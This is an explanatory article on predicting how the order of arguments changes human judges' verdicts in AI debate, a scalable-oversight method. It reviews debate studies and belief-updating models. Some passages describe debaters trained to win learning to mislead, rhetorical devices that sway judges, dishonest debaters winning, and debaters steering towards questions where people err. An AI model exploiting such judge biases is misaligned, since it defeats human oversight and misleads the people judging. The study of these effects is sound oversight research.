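# Predicting how argument order changes what persuades human judges in AI debate

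## AI debate, the human judge and the probability to be forecast

AI debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems on questions they cannot easily check for themselves. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. In training, the winning system earns the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. It is now one of several approaches to this kind of supervision, known as scalable oversight.

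Debate gives AI developers a usable training signal if human judges tend to choose the true answer after reading both sides. The signal is worse if judges tend to choose the smoother argument or the one they read first. It would therefore help to know in advance how likely a judge is to side with a given argument, and whether that forecast still holds when the same arguments appear in the opposite order. The change of order is the harder test because it can change which side wins without changing which answer is true, and a forecaster who has only learned to spot strong arguments will miss this effect.

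### What happens in a debate

Irving and colleagues described debate as a zero-sum game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. The agents then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, which favours Alaska until Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know anything about passports at the start, and nobody has to list every consideration about beaches and February weather, because each debater has a reason to raise the point most likely to defeat the other.

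The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it before deciding. With only Bob in the room, the passport problem might never come up. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran both protocols with human judges on little-known scientific and technological developments, and asked for an answer before and after. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy it slipped from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within noise. That is encouraging for debate, although 57.6% is not far above a coin toss when there are two answers to choose from. (The low starting point is partly by design, since the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic.)

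In the AI literature, "debate" can also mean several models discussing a question among themselves and then voting. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this from debate in front of a judge, and only the latter produces a verdict to forecast.

Debates also differ in what the debaters can see. In each round of a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first debater's text before answering. In a simultaneous debate, both write without seeing the opponent's text for that round, though they can see earlier rounds. This difference determines whether researchers can isolate the effect of order.

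In an experiment from the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues had two programs, one honest and one lying, argue about which handwritten digit an image showed. The programs argued by revealing one pixel at a time to an image classifier that served as judge. With six pixels, and a liar that could change its claimed digit during the game, the honest program won 67.4% of games when it moved first and 81.5% when it moved second. The classifier received all the pixels at once, with no record of when each had appeared, so reading order cannot have contributed to the 14-point difference. The difference came entirely from play, because the program that moves later can respond to more. When the liar had to commit to a digit at the start, the difference shrank to 3 points.

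A sequential debate with a human judge combines that advantage with any effect of reading order on the judge. Irving and colleagues expected some asymmetry between the players and suggested correcting it by making the moves simultaneous or by playing each debate twice with the roles reversed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran both sequential and simultaneous debates with a model as judge. They could swap the order of the two texts only in the simultaneous debates, because in a sequential debate the second text answers the first and reversing them makes the exchange incoherent.

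The 2026 study, by largely the same team, used only simultaneous debates, with three turns per debater and at most 100 words per turn. The team made a second version of each debate by swapping the order of the two sides within the rounds, which turned 100 questions into 200 debates. Two versions with identical texts but swapped order form an order-swapped pair.

### Why the truth has to persuade

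Debate relies on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this holds for real judges, telling the truth is the best way to win, so training debaters to win pushes them towards honesty. Otherwise, the same training teaches them to mislead well. In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues treated the claim as something to test and listed ways it could fail, including belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may lose even if his rebuttal is sound.

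Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, focused on the judge. They suggested that debate corrects the biases of judges who reason well enough and supplies reasoning those judges could not have produced alone, but magnifies the weaknesses of judges below some threshold of reasoning ability. They said that the threshold was only an intuition and that they did not know which side of it people fall on.

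Language models of the time could not sustain a debate in natural language, so Irving and Askell proposed using human debaters instead and tried a few debates informally. In one, on a question in theoretical computer science, a layperson heard the whole debate and decided in favor of the dishonest debater. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. This is a single anecdote, but it is useful for forecasting verdicts. A forecaster could not have predicted this verdict from the quality of the arguments and would have needed to know what the judge thought the question meant.

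Models now debate fluently enough for researchers to test directly whether rhetorical devices sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people AI-written debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device: extra length, jargon, logical fallacies, or information placed to anchor the reader. Some devices supported the true accusation and others the false one. Overall, they moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had kept only debates in which the device had already moved at least one of six language models, so this estimate applies to debates selected for their potential to mislead. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the hope that a chance to reply cancels out such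 devices.

### Reasons to forecast a verdict

The oldest reason for predicting human judges' decisions is to save human time. In 2018, Irving and colleagues expected that developers would not have enough of it to judge every debate, so they proposed training a model to predict the human's decision and letting it judge most debates. They thought this feasible because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one, so the predictor could be less capable than the debaters and learn from less data. They also suggested checking the predictor by showing the same debate to it and to a person.

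Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list limited attention and throughput among five bottlenecks in human supervision, along with biased and context-sensitive judgement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to inspect only a tiny part of the transcript and the input, a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. But the theorem is about an ideal verifier. A person cannot judge an argument in English by looking at two dozen bits of it, and each verdict still takes minutes of somebody's attention.

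A stand-in judge is a language model asked to give the verdict a human would give, even when that verdict is wrong. It therefore needs different instructions from a model meant to judge well. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where a model learns by reinforcement from AI feedback, the judge is a language model whose prompt tells it to decide whether an answer is correct and to ignore persuasive language. That instruction is sensible for a judge meant to be accurate, but it would be a mistake for a stand-in, which has to be persuaded by whatever persuades people.

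Forecasts are useful even when humans do all the judging. Suppose a predictor gives one side a much better chance of winning when its text comes first. The texts are the same in both orders, so if the forecast is right, presentation partly decides the result, and a developer has reason to be suspicious of the verdict. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, a project page by the lead author of the detective-story study, covers the closely related question of whether the winner changes when the same advantage moves from one side to the other. The project's stated aim is to build realistic models of how people judge debates.

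Judges' errors also matter in safety arguments, the structured cases a developer would make that a system trained by debate is safe to deploy. Random errors should average out over a long training run, but systematic ones don't. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires one limit on human judges' systematic error and another on how far a simulated judge departs from the humans.

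Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, separates errors in known places from errors in unknown ones. For the unknown kind, he considers a protocol that tolerates mistakes on a small fraction of questions, but that fraction depends on which questions are counted. Debaters trained to win may steer towards odd questions on which people do badly, so a low error rate on the questions people normally meet gives little assurance. A predictor that could identify which debates are decided by presentation would move some errors from unknown places to known ones. However, it would have to keep working on the debates that trained debaters produce, which would be difficult.

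Scalable oversight protocols depend on stability, meaning that small changes in the input should not produce drastically different outcomes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* research agenda makes a related request for experiments with human subjects on the effects of small perturbations in practice. Swapping the positions of two texts is a very small perturbation because it changes none of the words.

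### The persuasion probability and the order gap

Irving's 2025 post models the human judge as a function that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers, because people can give different answers to the same question. The quantity to forecast is likewise a probability.

Take one finished debate between side A and side B, with the texts fixed. The persuasion probability p(A, first, J) is the chance that a judge drawn at random from a population J gives a verdict for A when A's text comes first. Exchange the positions, change nothing else, and the corresponding chance is p(A, second, J). The order gap is the difference:

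order gap of A = p(A, first, J) − p(A, second, J)

A positive gap means going first helps, and a negative gap means going second helps. A predictor is any system that outputs a persuasion probability before anyone knows the human verdict. It might be a formula, a trained model, a prompted language model, or a person.

In an invented example, side A wins 65% of verdicts when the judges read it first and 45% when they read it second, an order gap of 20 points. Every judge must choose A or B, so B wins 35% when read second and 55% when read first.

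| Side presented first | Verdicts for A | Verdicts for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 35% |
| B | 45% | 55% |

B wins 55% of verdicts when first and 35% when second, so its order gap is also 20 points. The two gaps are always equal when there are only two possible verdicts, because p(B, first, J) equals 1 − p(A, second, J) and p(B, second, J) equals 1 − p(A, first, J). Subtracting the second from the first gives A's order gap, so an experimenter can measure the gap from either side. Irving and Askell mention that a protocol could also allow ties. In that case the two gaps differ by however much the share of ties changes between the orders, and researchers have to state which side's gap they are reporting.

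In the invented debate, A wins 55% of verdicts averaged over both orders, a modest lead. But a large panel will usually vote for whichever side it reads first. A developer who ran the debate only once would get a clear winner and no sign that the order had determined the result.

### Whose probability it is

The definition includes the judge population J because the probability of persuasion can differ greatly between populations. Carro and colleagues recruited the judges for their 2026 study through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, accepted only people whose first language was English, and balanced them by prior belief. A probability estimated from that pool may not hold for other judges. Doctors, or people who all started with the false belief, could give a very different probability for the same debate.

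An average may not even describe any individual judge. In the same study, researchers instructed a language model (Claude Sonnet 4) to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic, then had it judge debates. After the debate, it was right 93% of the time with the true belief and 8% of the time with the false one. The pooled accuracy of 51% would suggest a wavering judge, but the model usually stuck to its assigned belief in both conditions.

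Similarly, the 20-point order gap in the running example gives only the minimum share of individual judges who are sensitive to order. Suppose each judge has a fixed response to each version. Some choose A in both orders, some choose B in both, some choose whichever side comes first, and some choose whichever comes second. The order gap is the share who favour the first side minus the share who favour the second. A gap of 20 points fits a population in which 20% always follow the first side and nobody follows the second. It also fits one in which 55% follow the first side, 35% follow the second, and the remaining 10% choose the same side in both orders. From the four percentages in the table, we can tell only that between 20% and 90% of judges could be changing their verdict with the order. Showing both versions to the same person would help, but by the second reading the person has already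 seen the arguments.

### Verdicts, changes of mind and single arguments

The persuasion probability counts all votes for A, even though persuading someone ordinarily means changing their mind. A judge who believed A all along and skimmed the debate counts towards the 65% as much as one who switched to A. Measuring belief change requires asking judges for an answer both before and after the debate, as Carro and colleagues did. The rise they found, from 41.3% to 57.6%, is still a net figure, because judges who moved from right to wrong offset some of those who moved from wrong to right.

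A judge's own confidence is also a separate number, because it is an estimate of the judge's chance of being correct, not of how many other people would vote the same way. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked human judges how sure they were before and after a debate or a consultancy, and compared the answers with how often the judges were right. The average squared error of the stated confidence fell from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy, where judges became overconfident.

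A persuasion probability applies to one side of a whole debate, against a particular opponent's text. Alice's point about the passport is decisive until Bob mentions the expedited service, after which it has almost no effect, so we can't sensibly say how persuasive the point is by itself.

Carro and colleagues found a version of this in 2025. Models won debates more often when defending positions they had endorsed beforehand, but when a model compared single arguments side by side, it rated the ones written against the debater's own belief as better. Different models judged the debates and the single arguments, which may explain some of the mismatch. The result is still a good reason not to forecast debates by adding up scores for their arguments. The win rate that this team and others report, the share of verdicts a given debater wins, is also an average over many debates and can hide large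 differences between them.

### What "order" refers to

"Order" can mean three different things in debate experiments. The order gap measures only the main one, which is which side the judge reads first. In a debate with several rounds, this usually means first within each round, so the judge alternates between the sides instead of reading one complete case and then the other. An order gap measured with one of these layouts may not carry over to the other.

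A debater also chooses the order of points within its own case, and can lead with the strongest evidence or save it for the rebuttal. One device in the detective-story study was meant to produce anchoring, the tendency to lean on whatever one learned first. To do this, Liu and colleagues changed where information the reader had already met reappeared in one side's argument. An order-swapped pair leaves both sides' texts unchanged, so it cannot show the effect of such an edit.

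Finally, the order in which experimenters ask their questions may affect the judge's answers. A judge who gives an answer before reading the debate may stick to it afterwards. If so, a study of belief change would record a different persuasion probability for the same debate than a study that asks only for a verdict. Irving and colleagues suggested asking for the judge's opinion after different statements to test whether a debate is converging, since a debate is not working if each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the very end. Liu and colleagues asked their questions about bias only after the verdict, so that readers would not be prompted to look for tricks. To measure an order gap, experimenters have to keep the points and the questions in the same order while the two sides swap places.

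### Persuaded and correct

The running example leaves open which side is right. If A is the true answer, judges are 65% accurate when they read A first and 45% accurate when they read B first. If A is false, the same verdicts make them 35% and 55% accurate. A predictor that output exactly the percentages in the table would be perfect in either case, but nobody could learn from it whether A is true. Even an answer with a persuasion probability of 95% may be false but very well argued.

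This separation lets researchers test a predictor of human judges on questions where they cannot measure the judges' accuracy. Scoring a forecast of verdicts requires only the verdicts, which researchers can collect for any question on which people will read a debate. Measuring accuracy also requires an answer key, which does not exist for the questions debate is meant to help with.

When the question has a known answer, argument order can also affect judges' accuracy. Liu and colleagues report that their judges identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The design doesn't establish that order caused this 22-point difference, because the side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two of the four stories and always second in the other two. Some of the difference may come from the stories themselves, and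 separating the two effects would require presenting each debate in both orders.

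## How presentation order has changed verdicts in AI debates

If speaking order caused the 22-point difference in accuracy among the detective-story judges, its effect is large. But a model judge reading sequential debates favoured the second speaker instead, and the researchers who prepared each debate in both orders pooled the two orders when they reported human verdicts. Order probably matters to human judges, but these experiments don't show how much, or whether the first speaker always benefits.

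### The first speaker's advantage in the detective debates

Liu and colleagues built 68 debates from four short stories. Each story had one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side used a rhetorical device, eight for each side. The two sides alternated for six turns, each laying out facts, then accusing its suspect, then answering the other side's accusation. Each of the 369 judges read a single debate without seeing the original story, and earned a small bonus for picking the side that accused the culprit. The turns opened one at a time after a countdown, and judges could vote only after marking all six as read, so every judge saw the first speaker's turn first.

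Judges were right 63% of the time when they read the side accusing the culprit first (179 judges) and 41% of the time when they read it second (190 judges). The 95% interval for the difference is about 12 to 32 points. In the four plain debates the difference was larger, 75% against 32%, but only 72 people judged those. The rhetorical devices also seemed to work better for the side that spoke first. Judges picked the side using a device 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% of the time when it spoke second.

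These findings mostly restate one fact, which is that the first speaker won 61% of all verdicts. A vote for the first speaker is correct when that speaker accuses the culprit and wrong when that speaker accuses the innocent rival. If the first speaker wins about 60% of the time in both situations, judges are therefore about 60% accurate in the first and 40% accurate in the second. The first speaker won 63% of verdicts when right and 59% when wrong, a difference of only four percentage points in favor of the truth.

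The same arithmetic gives the result for the devices. In the debates that contained one, the first speaker won 58% of verdicts and the second speaker won 42%, a gap of about 17 points. The device belonged to the first speaker in half of those debates and to the second speaker in the other half, so its own effect cancels out of the comparison.

The first speakers may have won so often because speaking first helped, or because they had better cases.

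### Why the stories get in the way

The debater who accused the culprit always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two. Liu and colleagues argue that this balance makes it possible to estimate position effects "without confounding", because position is unrelated to which side is right and to which side uses a device. Both points are correct, but position is still tied to the story, since no story appears in both orders. Neither the appendix nor any reanalysis of these verdicts can therefore compare the two orders within a story.

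The appendix gives accuracy by story for the 242 judges whose written explanations the team analysed. The table's last column uses votes from 5-Minute Mystery, a website where readers of the full stories vote on each suspect. The column shows the culprit's share of the guilty votes cast for either the culprit or the rival.

| Story | Who spoke first | Judges correct | Judges choosing the first speaker | Culprit's share of website votes |
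|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | Culprit's accuser | 72% | 72% | 84% |
| Diamond necklace | Culprit's accuser | 66% | 66% | 53% |
| Stolen trophy | Rival's accuser | 51% | 49% | 86% |
| Missing briefcase | Rival's accuser | 29% | 71% | 58% |

Suppose speaking first has the same effect in every story. Let g be the order gap of the culprit's side, and let s be the accuracy a story would produce averaged over both orders. Accuracy is then s + g/2 in the first two stories and s − g/2 in the last two. Each story has its own s, so there are four measurements and five unknowns.

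With g at zero, the four values of s are the observed accuracies, 72, 66, 51 and 29. With g at 20 points, they become 62, 56, 61 and 39, and the stories look more alike. With g at −20 points, meaning that speaking first hurts, they become 82, 76, 41 and 19. All three values of g fit the verdicts perfectly, so we can't tell from the verdicts alone which is right.

The paper's p-value, below 0.001, doesn't show that speaking first caused the wins. It is calculated as if the 369 judges were independent, which is reasonable for testing whether first speakers won more often than chance. But testing whether their position was the reason requires comparing stories, and there were only four. If order had no effect and the team had randomly picked two stories to open with the culprit's accuser, there would still be a one-in-six chance that those were the two with the highest accuracy.

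The website votes offer some outside evidence of how hard each story was. By that measure, the trophy story was the easiest of the four, yet judges of its debates did no better than chance when the culprit's accuser spoke second. The necklace story was the hardest, yet two-thirds of its judges were right when the culprit's accuser spoke first. Both results are consistent with a first-speaker advantage. However, the website's readers had the whole story, while the judges had two selective accounts of it, so a culprit who is obvious in the original may be much less obvious in a debate.

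The team also screened the debates with six language models, which read the same transcripts in the same orders. A count of their listed decisions shows almost exactly the opposite pattern to the human result. The models were correct 43% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first (87 of 204) and 63% when that side spoke second (129 of 204). They may have been responding to the strength of the cases, which would mean that the first speakers had weaker cases and that the effect of order on the human judges was even larger than 22 points. Or they may simply favour whichever side speaks second, in which case their verdicts don't show which cases were stronger.

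A real first-speaker advantage among these human judges seems more likely than not. But the true effect could easily be larger or smaller than 22 points, and that estimate isn't a reliable guide to other sets of debates.

The order of the two sides in these debates looks easy to swap. When generating a rebuttal, the team gave the debater a fixed summary of the opponent's claim and withheld the opponent's actual wording. The debates were therefore close to simultaneous, even though judges read them as alternating speeches. Swapping the sides should leave most of the debates coherent, and would give every story a version in each order.

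### Debates prepared in both orders

In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues used 100 pairs of debates that differed only in the order of the arguments, so a difference in verdict within a pair can't come from the topic or the wording.

The study spread its 507 human judges over five experiments, and the 16-point rise in accuracy with debate comes from only the 92 who judged a debate alone. If similar numbers of judges read each of the two orders, the true side can't look more persuasive in this kind of average merely because it had the better position.

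Neither the main results nor the detailed tables on human judges separate the verdicts by order, so the order gap for human judges can't be compared with the 22-point gap from the detective stories. The team has released its data and code, so anyone could calculate the human gap if the files record which version each judge read.

The estimate would be rough, because with 92 judges split evenly between the orders, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 20 points either way. Roughly 230 more people in the group experiments also read a debate and answered alone before any discussion. Adding them would reduce the margin to about 11 points, enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the detective study but not a modest one. Since there are 200 versions, we could estimate only the average gap across the whole set, not the gap for each debate.

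Order may have a smaller effect here than in the detective debates. Only 23 of the 92 judges changed their answer after reading, 19 from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. These judges chose a statement and gave their confidence before reading either debater's argument, and they may have stuck with that choice whichever debater went first, whereas the detective judges knew nothing about the case until the first speaker described it. This explanation is a guess, since no experiment here varied whether judges answered beforehand.

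Language models judged the same pairs. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, was right 72.3% of the time before reading the debates and 47.5% afterwards. Voting by position could explain the second figure, because a judge that always votes for the first side, or always for the second, is right exactly half the time on a set made entirely of order-swapped pairs. Finding the false side as convincing as the true one could also explain it, and the pooled accuracy isn't enough to determine which happened.

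Swapping the order of the arguments in a debate study removes position bias from the average accuracy, but individual verdicts may still depend heavily on order.

### An advantage for the second speaker

The evidence in the other direction comes from *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). The study used 145 questions without a correct answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. Four language models debated one another in every pairing, with three turns each of about 200 words. Each pairing produced 290 sequential debates, for a total of 1,740. The only judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

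If position made no difference, the second debater would win about 145 of the 290 debates in a pairing, and chance would rarely push the total above about 161. In five of the six pairings, the second debater won far more than that. The exception was OpenAI's o3 against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Carro and colleagues attribute this to the format. In a sequential debate of three rounds, the second debater can answer all three of the opponent's turns, while the first can answer only two because the debate ends with the second debater's third turn. In a simultaneous debate of the same length, each side can answer only two turns because neither can reply to the other's closing turn.

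Because that rebuttal is part of the text, the second debater's extra wins don't measure the order gap. The two could even have opposite signs, since a judge might lean towards whatever comes first and still vote for the second speaker because their rebuttals are better.

The way debaters received their positions may also have contributed. The opening debater chose its position after reading a description of a judge whose views the researchers had designed to conflict with the model's own, and models often switched to the position this judge would like. But the judge that actually decided the debates had no assigned views and had instructions to be objective. Opening debaters thus often argued against their own beliefs, and models in this study won less often when they did so.

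Each model opened some debates and went second in others, so differences in skill between models can't explain the result. This problem remains, though, because the model that opened was always the one that chose. Assigning positions at random would show how much of the second debater's advantage would be left.

The team also ran simultaneous debates and had the judge read each one in both orders, but averaged over the orders when reporting the results. Across the 24 verdicts on each question, the judge chose the same position 84.5% of the time on average. Because the two orders were equally common, the widest split consistent with that average is 100% in one order and 69% in the other. The average gap between orders was therefore at most about 31 points, and it could be close to zero.

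### Why the direction could change

The detective debates and the moral debates differ in several ways that could each favour a different speaker.

The debates differ most obviously in format. A sequential debate gives the second speaker an extra reply, which the detective debates did not. The detective debates instead gave the first speaker the unusual privilege of introducing the case to judges who had never heard of it. Liu and colleagues asked each side to present facts favourable to itself at this stage, so judges first learned what happened from the first side's choice of facts. When judges already know the question and both answers, the opening turn has less to introduce.

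Length may matter too. Judging by the countdown times, a full detective debate ran to roughly 600 to 830 words. The 2026 debates by Carro and colleagues had a limit of 600 words in total, and the 2025 debates ran to about 1,200. In a longer debate, more text separates the opening from the verdict, which might weaken whatever advantage an early impression gives. All three studies alternated between the sides, so the first speaker was only ever one turn ahead. Reading one complete case and then the other would separate the sides much more, and could produce a different gap from the same arguments. (Theories of why people favour early or late information make more specific predictions about this.)

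The judges also differed. A person reads a debate once, roughly in order, with limited memory and patience, while a language model has the whole transcript available when it answers. The instructions differed as well: the 2025 judge had to compare the arguments and explain its reasoning before naming a winner, while the detective judges chose a side first and could explain themselves afterwards. People and models produced opposite results on the same 68 detective transcripts, which is a good reason not to use a model's order preference as evidence of a human one.

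Finally, the questions differed in kind. Judges of a detective story have no reason to care which porter took a briefcase, but a model judging a moral dilemma may already lean strongly towards one answer. The high consistency of the 2025 judge suggests that it often did. A strong initial leaning leaves fewer close decisions that argument order could change.

These features changed together from one study to the next, so the results don't show whether people favour the first speaker and models the second, or whether the format explains the whole difference. Testing these explanations would require changing one feature at a time, for example by showing the same simultaneous debates to people and to models in both orders.

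### No constant bonus for speaking first

The simplest way for a predictor to account for order would be to estimate how persuasive each side is and then add a fixed bonus for speaking first. If we take the detective result at face value, the predictor would add 11 points to a side's persuasion probability when that side goes first and subtract 11 when it goes second.

For a side that wins 55% of verdicts averaged over both orders, the predictor forecasts 66% when the side speaks first and 44% when it speaks second. If judges in this setting lean slightly towards the second speaker, so that the true figures are 50% when the side speaks first and 60% when it speaks second, both forecasts are wrong by 16 percentage points. A predictor that ignored order and forecast 55% each time would be wrong by only 5.

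The size of the order effect can't be the same in every debate, even if its direction is. A side that wins 95% of verdicts on average across the two orders can have a gap of at most 10 points between them, because it can't win more than 100% in its better order. Adding the 11-point bonus would forecast an impossible 106%. Order can have a much larger effect in closely matched debates, though it may not. In the detective study, the share of judges choosing the first speaker ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the story, but some unknown part of that range reflects the cases themselves.

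The same confusion can enter a predictor through its training data. The first side usually wins in the detective verdicts, so a model trained on them could learn a rule about position even if those sides merely had better evidence. Such a model might predict new verdicts on the same four stories quite well, since the speaking order there never changes, and its mistake would show only when someone swapped the order.

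A predictor therefore needs to estimate the order gap separately for each debate, for a stated format and population of judges, and allow it to be positive, negative or close to zero. For people reading short, simultaneous debates about unfamiliar cases, it is defensible to start by assuming a small advantage for the first speaker. In other settings, it is safer to start from zero until there are verdicts from the same debates judged in both orders.

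## Models that turn argument strength and order into a probability

Forecasting an order gap requires a rule that converts two arguments and their order into a probability. Psychologists and statisticians have proposed several such rules, and psychologists have tested them mostly on mock trials. Under the oldest rule, order should make no difference.

### An ideal judge ignores the order

Under Bayes' rule, a judge starts with some odds that answer A is true and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio is how probable the evidence would be if A were true, divided by how probable it would be if B were true. Suppose the odds start even, A's text triples them and B's text halves them. The final odds are 1 × 3 × ½ = 1.5, which is a 60% belief in A. The judge's belief in A goes from 50% to 75% to 60% if A's text comes first, and from 50% to 33% to 60% if B's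 does.

This still works when the texts overlap. If B's text repeats something A concedes, whichever text the judge reads second adds less than it would if read first. Each ratio depends on what the judge has already read, but the product is the same in either order.

Departures from this benchmark are called primacy when early material weighs more and recency when late material does. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses the benchmark to test whether language models are consistent, by putting the same piece of evidence first or in one of three later positions and comparing the beliefs the model states. A consistent model would score about zero, and a positive score indicates primacy.

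A population of Bayesian judges would have an order gap of zero, even if they started with different beliefs and found different arguments convincing, because each judge would give the same verdict in both orders. An order gap too large to be chance therefore shows that some judges aren't updating as Bayesians, unless they learned something from the order itself.

### When the order is informative

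In a sequential debate, the judge can learn something from the order of the arguments. If Bob has read Alice's point about the passport and doesn't mention it, he probably has no answer, but his silence means nothing if he spoke before she raised it. A reasonable judge would therefore treat the same words from Bob as weaker evidence when he speaks after Alice than when he speaks before her.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, give a related reason why a weak argument can backfire. A listener who expects advocates to present their best evidence will take a weak argument as a sign that the advocate had nothing better. In an invented example, a side has a strong argument available 80% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. If it offers only a weak one, a listener who started at even odds would move to four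 to one against it. This can happen even if the weak argument is sound. The inference seems especially natural when the weak argument comes from the second speaker, who had something specific to answer.

Neither reason applies to an order-swapped pair made from a simultaneous debate, if the judge knows how the texts were written and that the experimenter chose the order. But a judge who assumes the second text is a reply may penalise it for ignoring points its author never saw. Researchers who want the order gap to measure bias need to explain the format to the judges.

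We could include order in Bayes' rule as one more piece of evidence. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, object that this is post hoc, because the theory gives no way to tell whether to expect primacy, recency or neither. That seems right, since we could fit the formula to any order effect after observing it, but couldn't use it to predict one.

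*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) departs less from Bayes' rule and does predict a direction. It models a person who isn't sure which starting beliefs are right, so they consider several, drop some after the first piece of information, and apply Bayes' rule to the rest. The dropped beliefs never come back, so early information has a lasting influence and the model produces primacy but not recency. A judge would behave like this if they settled on one reading of a question during the first speech and never reconsidered it.

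### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn (1992) built the best-known psychological model of order effects, the belief-adjustment model. It describes a person who holds a current belief and shifts it a little for each new item. The belief S in some claim lies between 0 and 1, and each item has a strength s, which is positive if it supports the claim and negative if it opposes it. The new belief S′ is:

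for positive evidence, S′ = S + b(1 − S)s

for negative evidence, S′ = S + aSs

The number a is the person's sensitivity to negative evidence, and b is their sensitivity to positive evidence. The terms S and 1 − S produce a contrast effect. The larger the current belief, the more bad news reduces it and the less good news raises it (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993, *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*).

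Suppose a and b both equal 1, and a judge who starts at 0.5 reads two equally strong speeches, one for the claim (s = 0.6) and one against it (s = −0.6).

| Order | Start | After the first speech | After the second speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Against, then for | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

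The second speech wins in both orders. The opposing speech lowers belief by 0.30 when it comes first and by 0.48 when it comes second, because by then there is more belief to remove.

Multiplying out the formulas for a supporting speech of strength p and an opposing speech of strength c gives a final belief that is a × b × p × c higher when the supporting speech comes second. In the example, the difference is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The difference can't be negative, so with constant sensitivities the model always predicts recency for conflicting evidence. It grows with the strength of either speech and doesn't depend on the starting belief. Two speeches on the same side produce no order effect, because each removes a fixed fraction of the remaining doubt and the fractions can be applied in any order.

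*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested several of these predictions. Participants showed recency when the items of evidence conflicted, and the effect was larger when the items differed more in value. It persisted even when participants had training meant to help them understand the task.

The model also predicts a smaller order effect when the sides alternate shorter turns. Suppose each side splits its case into three turns of strength 0.26, so that three unanswered turns would move a judge from 0.5 to 0.8, as the single speech did. If the sides alternate, the claim ends at about 0.44 when its supporter opens and 0.56 when its supporter goes second. The gap between the two orders is 13 points, down from 36 with complete speeches. An order gap measured on complete speeches could therefore greatly overstate the gap in an alternating debate,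 even with the same judges and almost the same arguments.

The model produces primacy only if the judge's sensitivity falls as they read on, which Hogarth and Einhorn expected in long series of evidence. In the two-speech example, order stops mattering if the second speech has 62.5% of its full effect. If tiredness reduces that to 30%, the claim ends at 0.66 when its supporter goes first and 0.34 when its supporter goes second. Allowing sensitivity to fall makes the model more realistic but also much harder to refute, because the direction of the order effect then depends on how quickly attention fades.

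A forecaster who uses the model also needs a rule for turning beliefs into votes, because S is one judge's belief, not the probability that the judge votes for a side. The rule matters as much as the argument strengths do. If judges vote for a side with probability S, the table implies an order gap of −36 points. If every judge has exactly these beliefs and votes for whichever side is above 0.5, the second speaker wins every vote and the gap is −100 points.

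### Judging point by point or at the end

The formulas assume that the judge revises their belief after every item. Hogarth and Einhorn thought that a person who answers only once, at the end, would instead make a single adjustment to an opening impression. For tasks that are short and simple, they predicted recency when people answer after each item and primacy when they answer only at the end. For complex tasks, they predicted recency in both cases, because people who can't hold everything in memory would adjust as they go.

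Qiao and Lagnado's *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025) tested how the order of evidence affects judgments of guilt, using a murder case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British mother accused of killing her children. The prosecution and defence each had four pieces of evidence. Of the 159 participants, about half answered after every piece and the rest answered only after each side's full set. Among those who answered piece by piece, the average probability of guilt was 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Their guilty and not-guilty verdicts also depended on the order. Among those who answered only after each full set, neither the probabilities nor the verdicts showed a reliable order effect.

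In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first side piece by piece and the second side all at once. The average judgment was 61% when the prosecution went last and 55% when the defence went last. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a true gap of 10 points or more.

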